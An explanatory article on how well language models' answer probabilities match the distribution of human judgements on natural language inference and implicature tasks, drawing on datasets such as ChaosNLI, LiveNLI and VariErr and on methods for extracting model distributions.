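# Whether language models' probabilities match the spread of human judgements on pragmatic reasoning tasks

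## What it means for a model's probabilities to match human judgements

People who read the same short text often disagree about what follows from it. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and researchers compare those probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 judgements on each of more than 4,600 items to create the ChaosNLI dataset. For one item, annotators read about a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute and judged the statement "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty answered that the statement was definitely correct, and the other fifty that the text left the matter open. Five people had labelled the same item for an older dataset, which lists "correct" as the right answer because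 three of them chose it and two chose "open".

The shares 50, 50 and 0 are the item's human judgement distribution. The model distribution is the set of probabilities a language model gives to the same answers, and it matches the human distribution if it is also near 50, 50 and 0. A model that puts 99% on "correct" agrees with the official label but gives almost no probability to the answer that the other half of people chose.

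### Tasks that call on more than the words

The parachute item is an example of natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a person or system reads a text and a statement, then picks one of three labels: entailment if the statement is true given the text, contradiction if it is false, and neutral if the text does not decide. Most of the items in ChaosNLI come from two large collections, SNLI and MNLI. The texts in SNLI are image captions, while those in MNLI come from nine sources of written and spoken American English (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024, *Lost in Inference*).

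On a strictly logical reading of the labels, the parachute item is neutral, because gliding does not guarantee safety. But ordinary readers also know that parachutes are meant to bring people down unharmed, so they may take safety for granted. This is pragmatic inference, which means using context and background knowledge to work out what is meant or likely beyond the literal meaning of the words.

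People accept only some inferences that are likely but not certain. Another ChaosNLI text describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and only 7 of 100 annotators accepted that she was listening to music; the other 93 chose neutral. The instructions told annotators who felt unsure to pick the category they thought best, which left much to their own judgement. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined several hundred MNLI items for possible sources of disagreement. Likely but uncertain inferences alone accounted for 29% of the first-round items for which they could identify a source.

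In abductive NLI, annotators judge only likelihood. They read how a situation began and how it ended, then choose which of two explanations more probably led from one to the other. In one ChaosNLI item, Sadie is on a huge hike, and luckily she pushes herself and reaches the peak. The two explanations are that she almost gave up halfway and that she wanted to get to the top. Both explanations fit the story, but the text entails neither. The annotators split 58 to 42 in favour of her almost giving up, perhaps because "luckily" suggests that she nearly failed.

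Implicature is the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker means without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she replies that she has to work. Alan will take this as a no, though she has not said so. A more regular case concerns the word "some". Listeners usually take "Some athletes smoke" to mean that not all of them do, though the sentence would still be true if every athlete smoked. A speaker can also cancel the inference by adding "Indeed, all do", which would make no sense if "not all" were part of what "some" means. An NLI item with "Some athletes smoke" as its premise and "Not all athletes smoke" as its hypothesis therefore has two defensible labels, neutral if "some" is read logically and entailment if it is read as listeners usually understand it.

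### From scores to probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, according to the glossary in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

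p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Here z_a is the score of token a, and the sum runs over all the tokens being compared. Suppose the letters A, B and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and their scores are 2.0, 1.6 and −1.0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 58%, 39% and 3%. If the top score rises to 6.0 and the others stay the same, the ranking of the answers doesn't change, but the probability of A rises to almost 99%. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) obtains model distributions for NLI items this way, from the scores of the three answer letters. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

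A model's probabilities reflect different things depending on how developers trained it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of writing. Its probabilities approximate how often people write one continuation rather than another, which differs from how often people would judge a statement true. For example, Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

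Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with helpful responses, and commonly also by rewarding outputs that people prefer. They reward each response separately, so without other constraints a model would maximize its average reward by putting all its probability on the best response. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained distribution. A reasoning model is trained further, with reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning before it answers. That reasoning may already contain the answer when the model reaches the answer token.

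### What a figure of 60% can mean

If a model gives entailment a probability of 60%, the figure could be a forecast that 60 people in 100 will choose entailment. It could also represent a typical reader's judgement that the statement is 60% likely to be true. Or it could be the model's confidence, an estimate of how often answers like this one are correct.

Researchers test a model's confidence by checking its calibration. In an example from *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024), a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a probability of 0.9 gets 90 of them right. This test needs many predictions and a correct answer for each. A forecast of the share of people who choose each answer needs no correct answer, and researchers can check it on a single item by asking enough people. Baan and colleagues point out that an even spread of probability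 is ambiguous between these two readings. Either people find all the answers plausible or the prediction deserves no trust, and a user cannot tell which from the probabilities alone.

The share of people who choose an answer is easier to confuse with how certain each person is, and the two may sometimes coincide. In one MNLI item, somebody remarks that a thing is absurd and "Sir James nodded again". The statement to judge is that Sir James thinks it absurd. Of 100 annotators, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that the annotators may all have had a similar view of how likely a nod is to mean agreement, and that the shares then reflect that view. They interpret other items differently. In one, the text complains that a venue is not large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed in, and the statement is that it does not hold many people. Three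 annotators chose entailment, two chose contradiction and none chose neutral. They seem to have used different standards for "many", so an average of their answers would not match any one annotator's view. Jiang and de Marneffe had no direct evidence of what annotators were thinking, and proposed collecting it with sliding scales and written explanations.

Experiments on implicature come closer to such evidence. In *Some Differences in Some*, Heyman and Schaeken (2015) had 139 Dutch-speaking students judge 20 sentences such as "Some oaks are trees", which is logically true but false if "some" is taken to imply "not all". The "not all" reading accounted for 57% of answers among students who saw a normal typeface and 60% among those who saw one that was hard to read. These shares came mostly from students who answered consistently, although the pooled answers look like mild uncertainty. After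 excluding nine students who did badly on control sentences, Heyman and Schaeken estimated that 45% of the rest consistently followed the "not all" reading, 34% consistently did not, and 21% switched between the two.

Someone with only a slight preference could give the same answer 20 times, so consistent answers don't necessarily show certainty. Riedler and colleagues asked about certainty directly, having five annotators judge each of 225 text items and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 where all five agreed and 4.67 where they split three to two, which is the 60% case. Confidence was a little lower when people disagreed and stayed well above the middle of the scale. Five annotators per item give only a rough estimate of the split, but the ratings don't support the idea that people in a divided group are individually unsure. Researchers who want each person's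 certainty have to collect it separately, as in Uncertain NLI, a framework for predicting subjective probabilities of entailment. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites it as an alternative to coarse labels.

Wagner and Abend distinguish between how many people hold a view and how likely the view is to be right. They cite a survey of American adults in which about 10% said that the Earth is flat. A model with access to the evidence should not give a flat Earth a 10% chance. The share of people who hold a view can also understate its probability. If many people judge independently and their mistakes are random, a view held by 60% of them has far more than a 60% chance of being right, because the mistakes tend to cancel out.

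That argument works when a fact determines the correct answer. It applies less well to the parachute item, where it is hard to define a correct answer except by how competent readers interpret the sentence. For tasks with this kind of variation, Baan and colleagues would use the model's distribution over answers to represent human disagreement and handle the risk of error with a separate mechanism. In comparisons with human judgement distributions, a model probability of 60% likewise means that 60% of people choose the answer.

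### The majority answer and the split

For most of its history, NLI research has scored models on a single label per item, but a high score on this measure does not mean that a model's judgements are close to people's in general. In one item from Madaan and colleagues, the text says that one could of course annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the statement is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea". Sixty-nine annotators chose contradiction and 31 chose neutral. Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, chose neutral. The benchmark counts that as a mistake, though nearly a third of the annotators made the same choice.

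A model that put 100% on contradiction would get full marks for accuracy, but 31 percentage points of its probability would be misplaced relative to the human split. A model that put 49% on contradiction and 51% on neutral would be marked wrong, but with only 20 points misplaced. The second model would therefore match the human distribution more closely despite scoring lower on accuracy.

Putting all the probability on one label is reasonable if the goal is to agree with one annotator picked at random. Answering "contradiction" every time succeeds 69% of the time, while answering in proportion to the human shares succeeds only about 57% of the time (0.69² + 0.31²). Wagner and Abend make the same point with a biased coin. The best way to predict the toss is always to name the likelier side, so the best predictor puts all the probability there, however small the bias. Training that rewards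 best answers therefore works against reproducing the split in human judgements. In tests of earlier models, Nie and colleagues saw no apparent correlation between accuracy on the majority label and closeness to the human distribution, and concluded that the two require different abilities.

### Who needs the split

A research team that uses a model instead of paid annotators may want only the majority label, and the model's top answer is often enough for that. If the team also wants to know which items divide readers, it needs the model to spread its probabilities across several answers on the items where people disagree. Otherwise, the dataset will show more agreement than human annotators would have reached.

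Developers also use models to judge text, for instance to decide which of two summaries is better. Some use a "jury" of several models instead of a single judge. Madaan and colleagues found that models' distributions are still much further from human ones than two groups of people's are from each other, and they note that this bears on whether such juries are viable. If all the models put nearly all their probability on the same answer, the jury will be unanimous even about a text on which human readers would disagree.

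A model's probabilities need to match human judgements most closely when the model replaces the participants in an experiment. A social scientist simulating a survey needs the model to reproduce the tenth of respondents who think the Earth is flat, but someone asking the same model about the Earth's shape does not. Even matching the share of people who give each answer may not be enough. If Heyman and Schaeken had replaced their students with a model that randomly answered "not all" 60% of the time, the pooled result would have looked about right, but the data would not have shown the two large groups of students who never changed their answer.

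## Collecting human judgements and separating disagreement from error

A human judgement distribution is an estimate that depends on which items researchers choose, how they word the question, whom they ask, how many people answer and how they handle annotators' mistakes. Researchers who want one correct label per item can collect a few labels and take the majority to filter out careless answers. This would also remove every reading that only a minority shares, so researchers who want the full distribution of judgements have to find careless annotators some other way.

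### Choosing the items

ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of its 4,645 items. Nie and colleagues drew the items from the development sets of three existing datasets, which researchers hold back to check a model while building it. They used the whole development set of abductive NLI. The SNLI and MNLI items already had five labels each, and they used only those on which exactly three of the five annotators had agreed.

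That choice suited a study of disagreement, but it makes the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI overstate how often people ordinarily disagree. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five earlier annotators had agreed. They measured the spread by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and rises as the labels spread out. Average entropy was 0.31 on these items and 0.80 on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. On most of the abductive items, which nobody had selected for disagreement, annotators were either close to consensus or close to an even split.

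| | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,532 | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Earlier labels per item | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Items with a new majority label | 10.6% | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Annotators who failed the entry test | 7.4% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Annotators blocked later | 1.3% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Annotators in the final data | 1,903 | 1,639 | 1,744 |

With 100 labels per item, the most popular answer changed on about a quarter of the disputed SNLI items and a third of the disputed MNLI items, or 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets of about 10,000 items each. Neutral became the majority label on 136 more SNLI items but on 138 fewer MNLI items, where entailment gained 228. If the new annotators had simply been stricter or more lenient than the old ones, both sets should have shifted the same way. Nie and colleagues thought MNLI's mixture of genres might explain the difference,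 but left the question open.

### Wording the question

ChaosNLI annotators had to decide whether a statement was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) instead asked whether a statement was most likely true, most likely false, or could be either. They let annotators choose several labels and had them explain each choice. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, covers 122 MNLI items.

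One LiveNLI text mentions that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the statement to be judged is that thousands of people come to see them. All five of the original MNLI annotators chose neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73% and entailment 23%, and one annotator explained that museums are places where many people come. That reasoning is sensible if the question is what is most likely, but weak if the question is what is definitely correct. Different people annotated the item each time, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the question's wording.

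Researchers have argued about how precise the question should be since the early years of the task. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) recount the debate in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. Zaenen and colleagues wanted a definition that fixed how much world knowledge a reader may use. Manning replied that the question should feel natural to untrained people, because the aim is to model the inferences people make in practice. Most builders of later datasets sided with Manning. As a result, some of the disagreement in their data comes from people answering slightly different questions.

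Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used a slider. One end meant that the statement was definitely true, the other that it was definitely not true, and the centre, zero, that the text left it open. A slider records degrees of belief that three labels would hide, but people use it differently, so one person may put "very likely" where another puts "certain". To correct for this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each person's ratings within each batch of 20 to have the same average and spread. After rescaling, zero no longer means exactly "undecided", because a batch of mostly true statements would shift it. To compare the ratings with a model that chooses among labels, they went back to the raw scores and divided the scale into equal parts. Researchers who collect labels from the start avoid these steps, which is one reason most comparisons with language models use labels.

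### Screening out carelessness

Nie and colleagues recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. To catch careless workers, they needed items on which a wrong answer would indicate carelessness rather than disagreement. They took candidates from the training portions of the three source datasets, collected 50 labels for each, and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed.

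Nie and colleagues used these unanimous items to screen, train and monitor annotators. New annotators first answered five, and a single mistake meant exclusion. Those who passed answered 10 to 12 more, and after each mistake they saw the expected label and a reminder to concentrate. Anyone with an accuracy below 75% had to stop. During the main annotation, about one item in ten was a hidden unanimous item. Nie and colleagues blocked annotators whose accuracy on the hidden items fell below 75% or who got four in a row wrong.

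Annotators could take the minority view on every disputed item and stay in the study, but the screening could still shape the results indirectly. The entry test required five expected labels in a row, and someone who gives the expected label on nine clear items out of ten has only a 59% chance of passing (0.9⁵). About 40% of applicants failed it for SNLI and MNLI, against 7% for abductive NLI. If carelessness were the main cause, the two rates should be closer, although guessing is easier in abductive NLI, which has two possible answers instead of three. The gap suggests that many of those who failed were attentive but understood "definitely correct" or "neither" differently from the majority. The feedback then taught the remaining annotators to use the labels as expected. Their average accuracy on the unanimous items rose as they worked and levelled off at around 92%.

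This kind of screening also depends on the test items being clear. Jiang and colleagues tried to filter LiveNLI responses by the answers to control items from an existing dataset, but this did not work. Even on the 12 LiveNLI items where all five MNLI annotators had agreed, people gave legitimate reasons for choosing other labels. Agreement among five people is therefore weak evidence that an item has only one reasonable answer, and the 50 labels behind each ChaosNLI test item provide stronger evidence.

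Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had no test items. They calculated how closely each worker's ratings followed those of others who had rated the same pairs, and removed 14 of 509 workers as outliers. This filter can remove people who move the slider at random, but it may also remove careful readers with unusual standards. They removed another 37 workers who had too few usable ratings.

### How many people to ask

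If a share p of a population would choose an answer, the share in a random sample of n people typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/n). When half of the population would choose the answer, this error is about 22 percentage points with five people, 5 points with 100, and 2.5 points with 400. The 50 to 50 split on the parachute item is therefore compatible with a true share between about 40% and 60%.

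Small panels also miss minority readings. A reading that 5% of people share will be absent from 77% of five-person panels, but from fewer than 1% of 100-person panels. Even the majority label is unreliable in a small panel. If 60% of people would choose entailment and the rest neutral, a majority of five annotators will choose neutral about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time for 100 annotators.

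The headphones item shows how misleading five labels can be. Three of the five SNLI annotators accepted that the woman was listening to music, which made entailment the official answer, whereas 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If the true share for entailment is 7%, a majority of five annotators will choose it only about three times in a thousand. But SNLI's development set has 10,000 items, and by selecting those with a three-to-two split, Nie and colleagues also selected chance majorities like this one. Differences between the two groups of annotators, or between the questions they answered, may also have contributed.

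Asking 100 people is expensive but affordable. Half of the judgements in ChaosNLI took less than about 13 seconds each, and Nie and colleagues paid annotators up to $0.50 on average for every ten. At that rate, the 464,500 released labels would have cost about $23,000. The work took about a month, largely because of the screening.

### Whether disagreement persists with new people

Asking more people reduces sampling error, but a wide spread of answers could still be noise around a single true answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski designed a test to distinguish such noise from real disagreement. They took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair. After cleaning, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

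For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. The simpler model was a single bell curve, as one would expect if everyone had the same answer in mind and missed it by random amounts. The other was a mixture that could use several bell curves if that fit the ratings better. They then checked which model gave a higher probability to the ten ratings they had set aside. If the extra peaks were accidents of the first sample, they should not help predict other people's ratings.

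For most pairs, the single-peak model did as well as the mixture. Where they differed, the mixture almost always did better. It rarely needed a third peak, but in 20% of pairs it had a second that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether a person who confesses to something must have done it.

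The result is good evidence that some splits recur among different people. But the held-out raters came from the same pool as the others, so it does not show that the splits would recur in another population. A bell curve also only roughly describes ratings on a slider that stops at both ends, and some second peaks may come from a single group whose ratings are skewed.

In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. They showed raters two single words, two sentences containing those words, or a paragraph followed by a sentence. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction while a smaller group stayed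 near neutral. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could make ratings more erratic, but random errors should widen a single peak rather than create a second one. The advantage of the mixture was also about twice as large for sentences and paragraphs as for single words.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then asked whether a model trained on ordinary labels already captured the split. They further trained BERT, an early Google language model, separately on each dataset. To be fair to the model, they kept only the 289 pairs on which its top answer matched both the original label and the new majority. The cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the human shares, where lower means a closer match, was still 0.37, while sampling variation alone would have given about 0.03. The model's uncertainty depended mostly on the dataset. It spread its probability over several labels for nearly every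 item in one dataset and concentrated it on a single label in another, whether or not people disagreed about the item.

### Why readers disagree

Annotators can disagree because of the text, the instructions or their own habits. Jiang and de Marneffe took this division from earlier work by Aroyo and Welty and used it to sort ten more specific reasons for disagreement. They examined 450 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and another 60 on which no three of the five original annotators had agreed.

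Ambiguous or vague wording was the second most common reason for disagreement, after likely but uncertain inferences. One text says technological advances generally come in waves, and the statement is that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two of 100 annotators accepted it, although not all technology is electronic. Implicature in the strict sense played a part in only 24 items. In one, a park received Corbett's name after India became independent, and the statement is "The park used to be named after Corbett." The phrase "used to" suggests the name has since changed, which the text does not mention. It is also unclear whether to judge the statement as of today or some earlier time. Annotators split almost evenly, with 36 for entailment, 34 for neutral and 30 for contradiction.

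Other splits come from gaps in the definition of the task. In one example, the text says that Nur Jahan, Jahangir's wife, built a monument for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. The statement says that her husband held that office. The statement is false if both sentences are about the same term of office, but otherwise both men could have served. Annotators chose all three labels, and neutral was the most common with 45 votes. The definitions don't apply when the statement is a question, because a question is neither true nor false. Even so, for the text "Where is art?" and the statement "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

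Annotators also tend to overlook small additions to a statement, and how often they do so depends on where the addition appears. Ninety-seven people accepted a statement that repeated a fact from the text and ended with "said the report", although the text mentioned no report. Thirty-two accepted the addition of "American" before the subject, and only 7 accepted the addition of "all year round", which changes what the whole sentence claims.

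People sometimes mostly agree on an item even when it contains a possible source of disagreement. At least 80 of 100 people chose the same label on a quarter of the items with small additions and on 18% of those that depended on the meaning of a word. Researchers therefore cannot tell from an item's wording alone how people's judgements will split.

Jiang and de Marneffe had to infer these reasons, but the LiveNLI annotators wrote theirs down. Their explanations broadly supported the list. For individual items, though, the reasons found in the explanations often differed from those the linguists had assigned (agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect). The explanations also showed that in 28 of the 122 items, people had judged different parts of the same statement, a common reason that the earlier list had not treated separately. For example, one statement was that the commentator George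 Stephanopoulos had a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators considered whether the following was very large, while others took that for granted and considered whether his stance explained it.

Annotators can interpret a text the same way but label it differently, or choose the same label for different reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a LiveNLI item in which annotators compared a text about an author who began with some hunches with the statement that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral, writing that the text did not settle whether they were realistic. Another chose contradiction, writing that the text had not described them as unrealistic. Both had noticed that the information was missing, and they differed only about which label to use. Giving different reasons for the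 same label is also common. In *LiTEx* (2025), which introduced a scheme for classifying such explanations, 61% of 1,002 SNLI items had more than one kind of explanation for the same label.

### Separating error from valid variation

Some disagreement is error, and in *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find it without assuming that the majority is right. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and explained each label they gave. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation.

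One item pairs a text saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and everyone later approved that explanation. A third chose contradiction, writing that the text says 5 or 6 cents, but withdrew that explanation in the second round. Contradiction therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators found the explanation reasonable.

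The annotators gave each of the 500 items an average of 1.76 different labels, for a total of 878. By this definition, 129 of these (15%) were errors. Removing them lowered the average to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. If researchers instead keep only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators approved, the average falls to 1.28. This stricter rule removes some of the minority views that a distribution is meant to record.

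The amount of error found depends heavily on how error is defined. In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues found that only six of more than 1,400 explanations showed a plain misreading. The VariErr annotators withdrew 11% of their own explanations, but some of these withdrawals were probably changes of mind, since the annotators had just read everyone else's reasons.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels in the VariErr data by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen them. Only 35 of the 100 rarest were errors, so deleting rare labels to clean the data would mostly have removed readings that a trained annotator had explained and still defended weeks later. Ranking the labels from least to most approved by the other annotators on the small VariErr panel found more errors, with 47 in the top 100. That comparison favours the panel, because its members also decided what counted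 as an error.

Removing errors does not necessarily produce a better estimate of the crowd's split. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) trained two small language models on the VariErr labels before and after the annotators' corrections, then tested them on other ChaosNLI items. Training on the corrected labels moved the models' distributions further from the human ones. For one model, the mismatch rose from 0.17 to 0.25 on a measure that heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to an answer that people chose. A plausible reason is that the crowd's labels still contain the kinds of answers that the four annotators withdrew, which a model trained on the corrected labels learns to rule out.

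In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) used the same data to ask whether errors come mainly from difficult items or from individual annotators. When they treated the consensus label as correct, error rates varied more between items than between annotators. When they instead relied on annotators' later verdicts on their own labels, nearly all the consistent variation was between annotators. On ambiguous items, annotators departed from the consensus more often but were less likely to withdraw their labels. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects stable personal readings. However, there were only four annotators, and the large differences between them could also mean that some were more willing than others to reject their own labels.

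### Whose judgements they are

Annotators' personal habits make the distribution depend on who is in the panel. Hong and colleagues compared the four VariErr annotators on the same items and found that one chose neutral for 44% of their labels and another for nearly 60%. In a panel of four, replacing one of these people with the other would noticeably change the results. This is much less of a problem for ChaosNLI, since more than 1,600 people contributed to each of its three sets. Each person judged about 90 items on average, so the 100 people who judged one item are mostly different from the 100 who judged the next.

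A large panel averages out individual habits but not the habits its members share. ChaosNLI used paid Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test of how they use three labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accepted only workers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand with a record of approved work. LiveNLI used 48 native English speakers from a commercial supplier. None of these groups is a random sample of English speakers. A second group of annotators chose each label in proportions close to the original ones on a sample of ChaosNLI items, but this shows only that the split is stable among people recruited for such work.

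The item about the author's hunches appears in both LiveNLI and VariErr. Three of the four crowdworkers whom Hong and colleagues compared chose contradiction, mostly reasoning that an author who is preparing to write about a subject, or has evidence for an idea, is unlikely to be far off. Three of the four VariErr annotators chose neutral because the text contains no judgement of the hunches. Training in linguistics may encourage the stricter reading. But the two groups also had different instructions, and with four people in each, the difference could easily be due to chance. All these datasets are in English, and Jiang and colleagues point out that other languages may have sources of disagreement that English lacks.

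## Getting a distribution of answers out of a language model

Researchers get the distribution of human judgements by counting people's answers. To get a comparable distribution from a language model, they can read the probability it assigns to each possible answer, sample its answer many times and count the results, or ask it to give a percentage for each answer. These methods often produce different distributions for the same item, so how closely a model appears to match people depends partly on the method.

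### Training a classifier

The oldest method uses a model that cannot write text, such as BERT. Researchers add a final layer with one output per label and train the model on a large set of labelled NLI items. For a new item, the layer produces three scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. All the probability goes to the three labels, and the result can't depend on the wording of a prompt because there is none. But every new task needs its own labelled training data.

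Training on single labels also pushes a classifier toward certainty, because the classifier minimizes its error on each item by giving that item's label a probability of 1, even if a second annotator would have chosen another. It could in principle learn how annotators usually split from similar items with different labels, but a large network can also fit each label separately. *Distributed NLI* (2021) cites tests by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and by Nie and colleagues as evidence that softmax outputs estimate the human distribution poorly. The paper reports better estimates from techniques developed to measure a classifier's uncertainty.

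### Reading the probabilities of the answer letters

Researchers can give a generative model an item as a multiple-choice question, ask for a single letter, and read the probabilities it assigns to A, B and C as the first token of its answer. This takes one pass through the model and no further training. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the method suited early base models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models are more likely to reply in sentences, whose first word may have nothing to do with the answer.

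*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways that reading a model's answer from its first token can go wrong. The model may start with something other than an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may start with a letter that is not its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", where the first token counts towards option A. The paper's remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the reply, such as "The answer is", so that an option letter is the natural next token.

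Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option the model chooses in its written reply. They gave six instruction-tuned models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The first-token and written answers differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals accounted for part of the mismatch, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions.

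The same problem appeared on a test of factual knowledge, where the smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers but 34.9% when graded on its first tokens. Current models may do better, since all six models date from 2023 or early 2024 and the larger Llama 2 models showed much less mismatch. Researchers can check this by reading a sample of the written answers.

### Turning scores into probabilities

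Even when the letters are the right tokens to read, researchers have to convert their scores into probabilities. Suppose a model's scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 20, 18 and 15. The table shows four ways to convert them. Softmax with a temperature divides each score by a chosen number, the temperature, before applying the usual softmax formula. A higher temperature gives a flatter distribution.

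| Conversion | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Softmax at temperature 10 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Softmax at temperature 20 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Each score divided by the sum of the scores | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

In the first row, entailment has a fairly high probability. In the other three, the probability is spread almost evenly across the answers, although the scores are the same.

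At least two studies have used the flatter conversions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, used both division by the sum and softmax at temperature 20 to compare two models with ChaosNLI. They argued that a low temperature would sharpen the distribution and could lose information about human variation. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also divided by the sum and used softmax at temperature 10 as a check.

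Only the first row gives the model's own probabilities. If the model generates text at the standard temperature of 1 and its first token is one of the three letters, that token will be the entailment letter 88% of the time. But the model can also start with other tokens. If "Sure" and other openings have a combined probability of 40%, the probabilities of starting with each of the three letters fall to about 53%, 7% and less than 1%.

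The other rows show transformations chosen by a researcher. Softmax at any temperature depends only on the differences between the scores, and so does the model's behaviour. Adding 100 to every score in the vocabulary would not change what the model writes. But it would change the result of dividing by the sum, which would turn scores of 120, 118 and 115 into 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. If 17 were subtracted from each of the original scores instead, leaving 3, 1 and −2, dividing by the sum would give 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which are not probabilities.

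*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) got some negative scores from GPT-4o and Mixtral, so it used softmax at temperatures of 10 and 20 instead. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) notes that a single raw score is hard to interpret, so it compares each label's score with the score for "none".

A transformed distribution can still be a better estimate of the human split. On 341 ChaosNLI items, Chen and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move to turn the model distribution into the human one. For Llama 3, the average was 28% with division by the sum and 26% with softmax at temperature 20, compared with 35% for a uniform guess. In small trials, the match improved as they raised the temperature from zero, then got worse as they raised it further.

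A researcher who chooses the temperature that best matches human data has fitted a predictor to that data. This is legitimate if the researcher fits the temperature on some items and tests it on others. The result then describes the model together with the adjustment, so a close match does not mean that the model would give varied answers without the adjustment.

### Answer order and answer letters

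Models can favour an option because of its position or its letter. One of the prompts that Wang and colleagues tried included a made-up example ending with "Answer: C". With this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest first-token probability on about 85% of questions, compared with 32% when another prompt just told it to start with a single letter. The example contained no real question or options, so the letter must have caused most of the shift.

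Researchers usually correct for position effects by repeating the question with the options in different orders and averaging the results for each label. Three labels have six orders, and Chen and colleagues used all of them, so each label appeared twice as option A. Five options have 120 orders, so researchers usually use a random sample of them.

Averaging over answer orders can make a biased model appear to reproduce human disagreement. Suppose a model ignores the text and always gives 90% to option A and 5% each to B and C. Over the six possible orders of three labels, each label averages 33%, as if the model had rated all three equally plausible. On an item that divides people evenly, this would count as a perfect match. Researchers should therefore report the variation between orders as well as the average, since the separate results would show that the model favours whichever label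 is listed as A.

### Scoring the full answer text

Some pragmatic tasks offer whole sentences as answers, for example several interpretations of an ironic remark. Researchers can compute the probability that the model would continue with each sentence rather than with its letter. They multiply the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of 50%, a four-token answer has a probability of about 6% and an eight-token answer about 0.4%. Using the average probability per token instead removes this penalty.

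Language models also tend to give common phrases higher probabilities than rare ones, whatever the question. Researchers can correct for this by comparing an answer's probability after the full prompt with its probability without the context. The same idea can also be worded in many ways, so the probability of one sentence is only part of the probability that the model would express that idea, and nobody can list all the possible wordings.

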